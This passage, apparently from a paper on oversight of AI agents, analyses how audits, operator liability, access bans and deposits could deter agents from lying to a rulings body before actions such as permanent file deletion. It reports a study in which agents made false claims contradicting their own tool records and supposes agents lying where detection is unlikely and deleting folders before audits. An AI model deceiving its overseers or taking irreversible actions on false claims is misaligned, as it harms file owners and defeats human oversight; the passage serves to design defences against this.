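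Strausz also shows that a penalty that is bad for every kind of requester can replace the separate evidence requirement. The system can attach the penalty to any message that should be discouraged. In most economic settings, a large fine would work.

### Whether the condition applies to an AI agent

An AI agent has no money or property to lose to a fine, so S and P may both be zero for it, which puts it in the first row of the audit table. Even a sanction that does affect the agent might not change its behavior. A penalty imposed next month can influence what the agent says today only if the agent expects the penalty and gives it some weight. The penalty can also influence later versions of the agent if the developer uses the result to train them.

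There is little evidence on this. In Smyth and colleagues' study, the agents' false claims contradicted their own tool records, so agents don't necessarily avoid lies that are easy to catch. But the study doesn't test the incentive condition, because a high q doesn't deter lying when there is no sanction. A direct test would tell agents the audit rate and the penalty, vary both, and measure how often they made false claims.

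The agent's speed is another difficulty. A taxpayer usually carries out one transaction at a time, while an agent could lie about a thousand folders and delete them all before the first audit.

These objections are strong against a system that punishes only the agent, but weaker if the loss falls on somebody with money and a reason to prevent the lie.

### Making the operator pay

The threat of losing a ruling is most likely to influence the operator. Even if punishment doesn't change the agent's behavior, the operator can choose a more reliable model, restrict the agent's access or require the agent to check its facts.

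*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a principal's liability for its agent's wrongs might affect the agent's conduct. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for loyal agents that will break the law when this serves their principals' interests. If the principal is liable, a henchman has some reason to avoid wrongs, especially those that are easy to detect and trace. In effect, the incentive condition then applies to the agent through its operator's possible financial losses.

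The same reasoning suggests that the agent would still lie where detection is unlikely. In the example, if investigators could trace only half as many lies to the operator, q would fall to 0.1 and the necessary penalty would rise from 20 to 70. Operators often control the logs that would expose them, so an outside body should keep the records that q depends on.

Existing law may not make the operator liable so easily. *Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for what its employees do at work, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it applies only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong). Applying it to an AI agent's operator would require treating the agent's own behaviour as tortious. They propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights, and they insist that this wouldn't excuse developers or users. To settle what an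 agent knew, they suggest treating it as knowing any information it received as input while working, much like the transcript test proposed earlier for voiding.

A rulings body could avoid the tort question by contract. It could require each operator, as a condition of access, to guarantee every controlling fact its agents state. A false statement would then breach the operator's guarantee, whether or not the law regards the agent as capable of wrongdoing.

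Liability is also weak where the operator is hard to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues cite government, where immunity rules often protect both officials and the state. For such high-stakes uses, they would require proof before deployment that the agent is designed to follow the law. This requirement doesn't rely on a later threat, but it needs a reliable test of how the agent will behave in use.

### Withdrawing access and taking deposits

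The rulings body could also ban a dishonest requester from future rulings. The penalty P is then the total value of the rulings the operator would otherwise have obtained. If each ruling is worth 0.5 to the operator, the ban must cover at least 40 rulings for P to reach the necessary 20.

A ban on the agent alone would achieve little, because the operator could start another copy. The ban must cover the operator, which requires the kind of identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose. Even then, it won't deter an operator that is about to close or needs only one ruling. Where rulings are voluntary, a banned operator can keep acting without them, and Givati's figures suggest that many taxpayers already prefer to do without rulings. At a gate, where actions need approval, a ban would burden the operator more, because each of those actions would have to wait for a person.

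A deposit avoids the problem of an operator that can't or won't pay. The operator hands over money before the agent acts, and loses it if the agent's statement turns out to be false. In the example, a deposit of 20 for one request has the same effect as a penalty of 20.

A thousand requests would tie up 20,000 if each needed its own deposit. A shared deposit can be much smaller, provided that the operator loses all of it when the authority discovers one lie. Suppose an agent lies in n requests before the authority completes any checks, and the checks are independent. Each lie still brings an expected profit of g − qS, or 4, after the ordinary sanction. The deposit D must therefore satisfy

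D × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ n(g − qS)

The bracketed term is the probability that the authority catches at least one lie. D is 20 for one request, about 45 for ten, and 4,000 for a thousand. Because the deposit must grow with the number of unchecked requests, a fixed deposit would work only if that number were limited. With a deposit of 45, the agent could make ten requests before having to wait for the authority to finish some of its checks.

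That limit also contains the damage if the agent ignores the threat, since it could destroy only ten folders before anyone noticed, instead of a thousand. But a shared deposit is harsh on honest operators, who could lose all of it over a single mistake. The authority should take the whole deposit only for lies it can prove, and for an innocent error take just enough to compensate the folder's owner.

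Even a large deposit may not be enough if the owner can't replace the files, so the classifier should still check the facts that decide its ruling before every permanent deletion.
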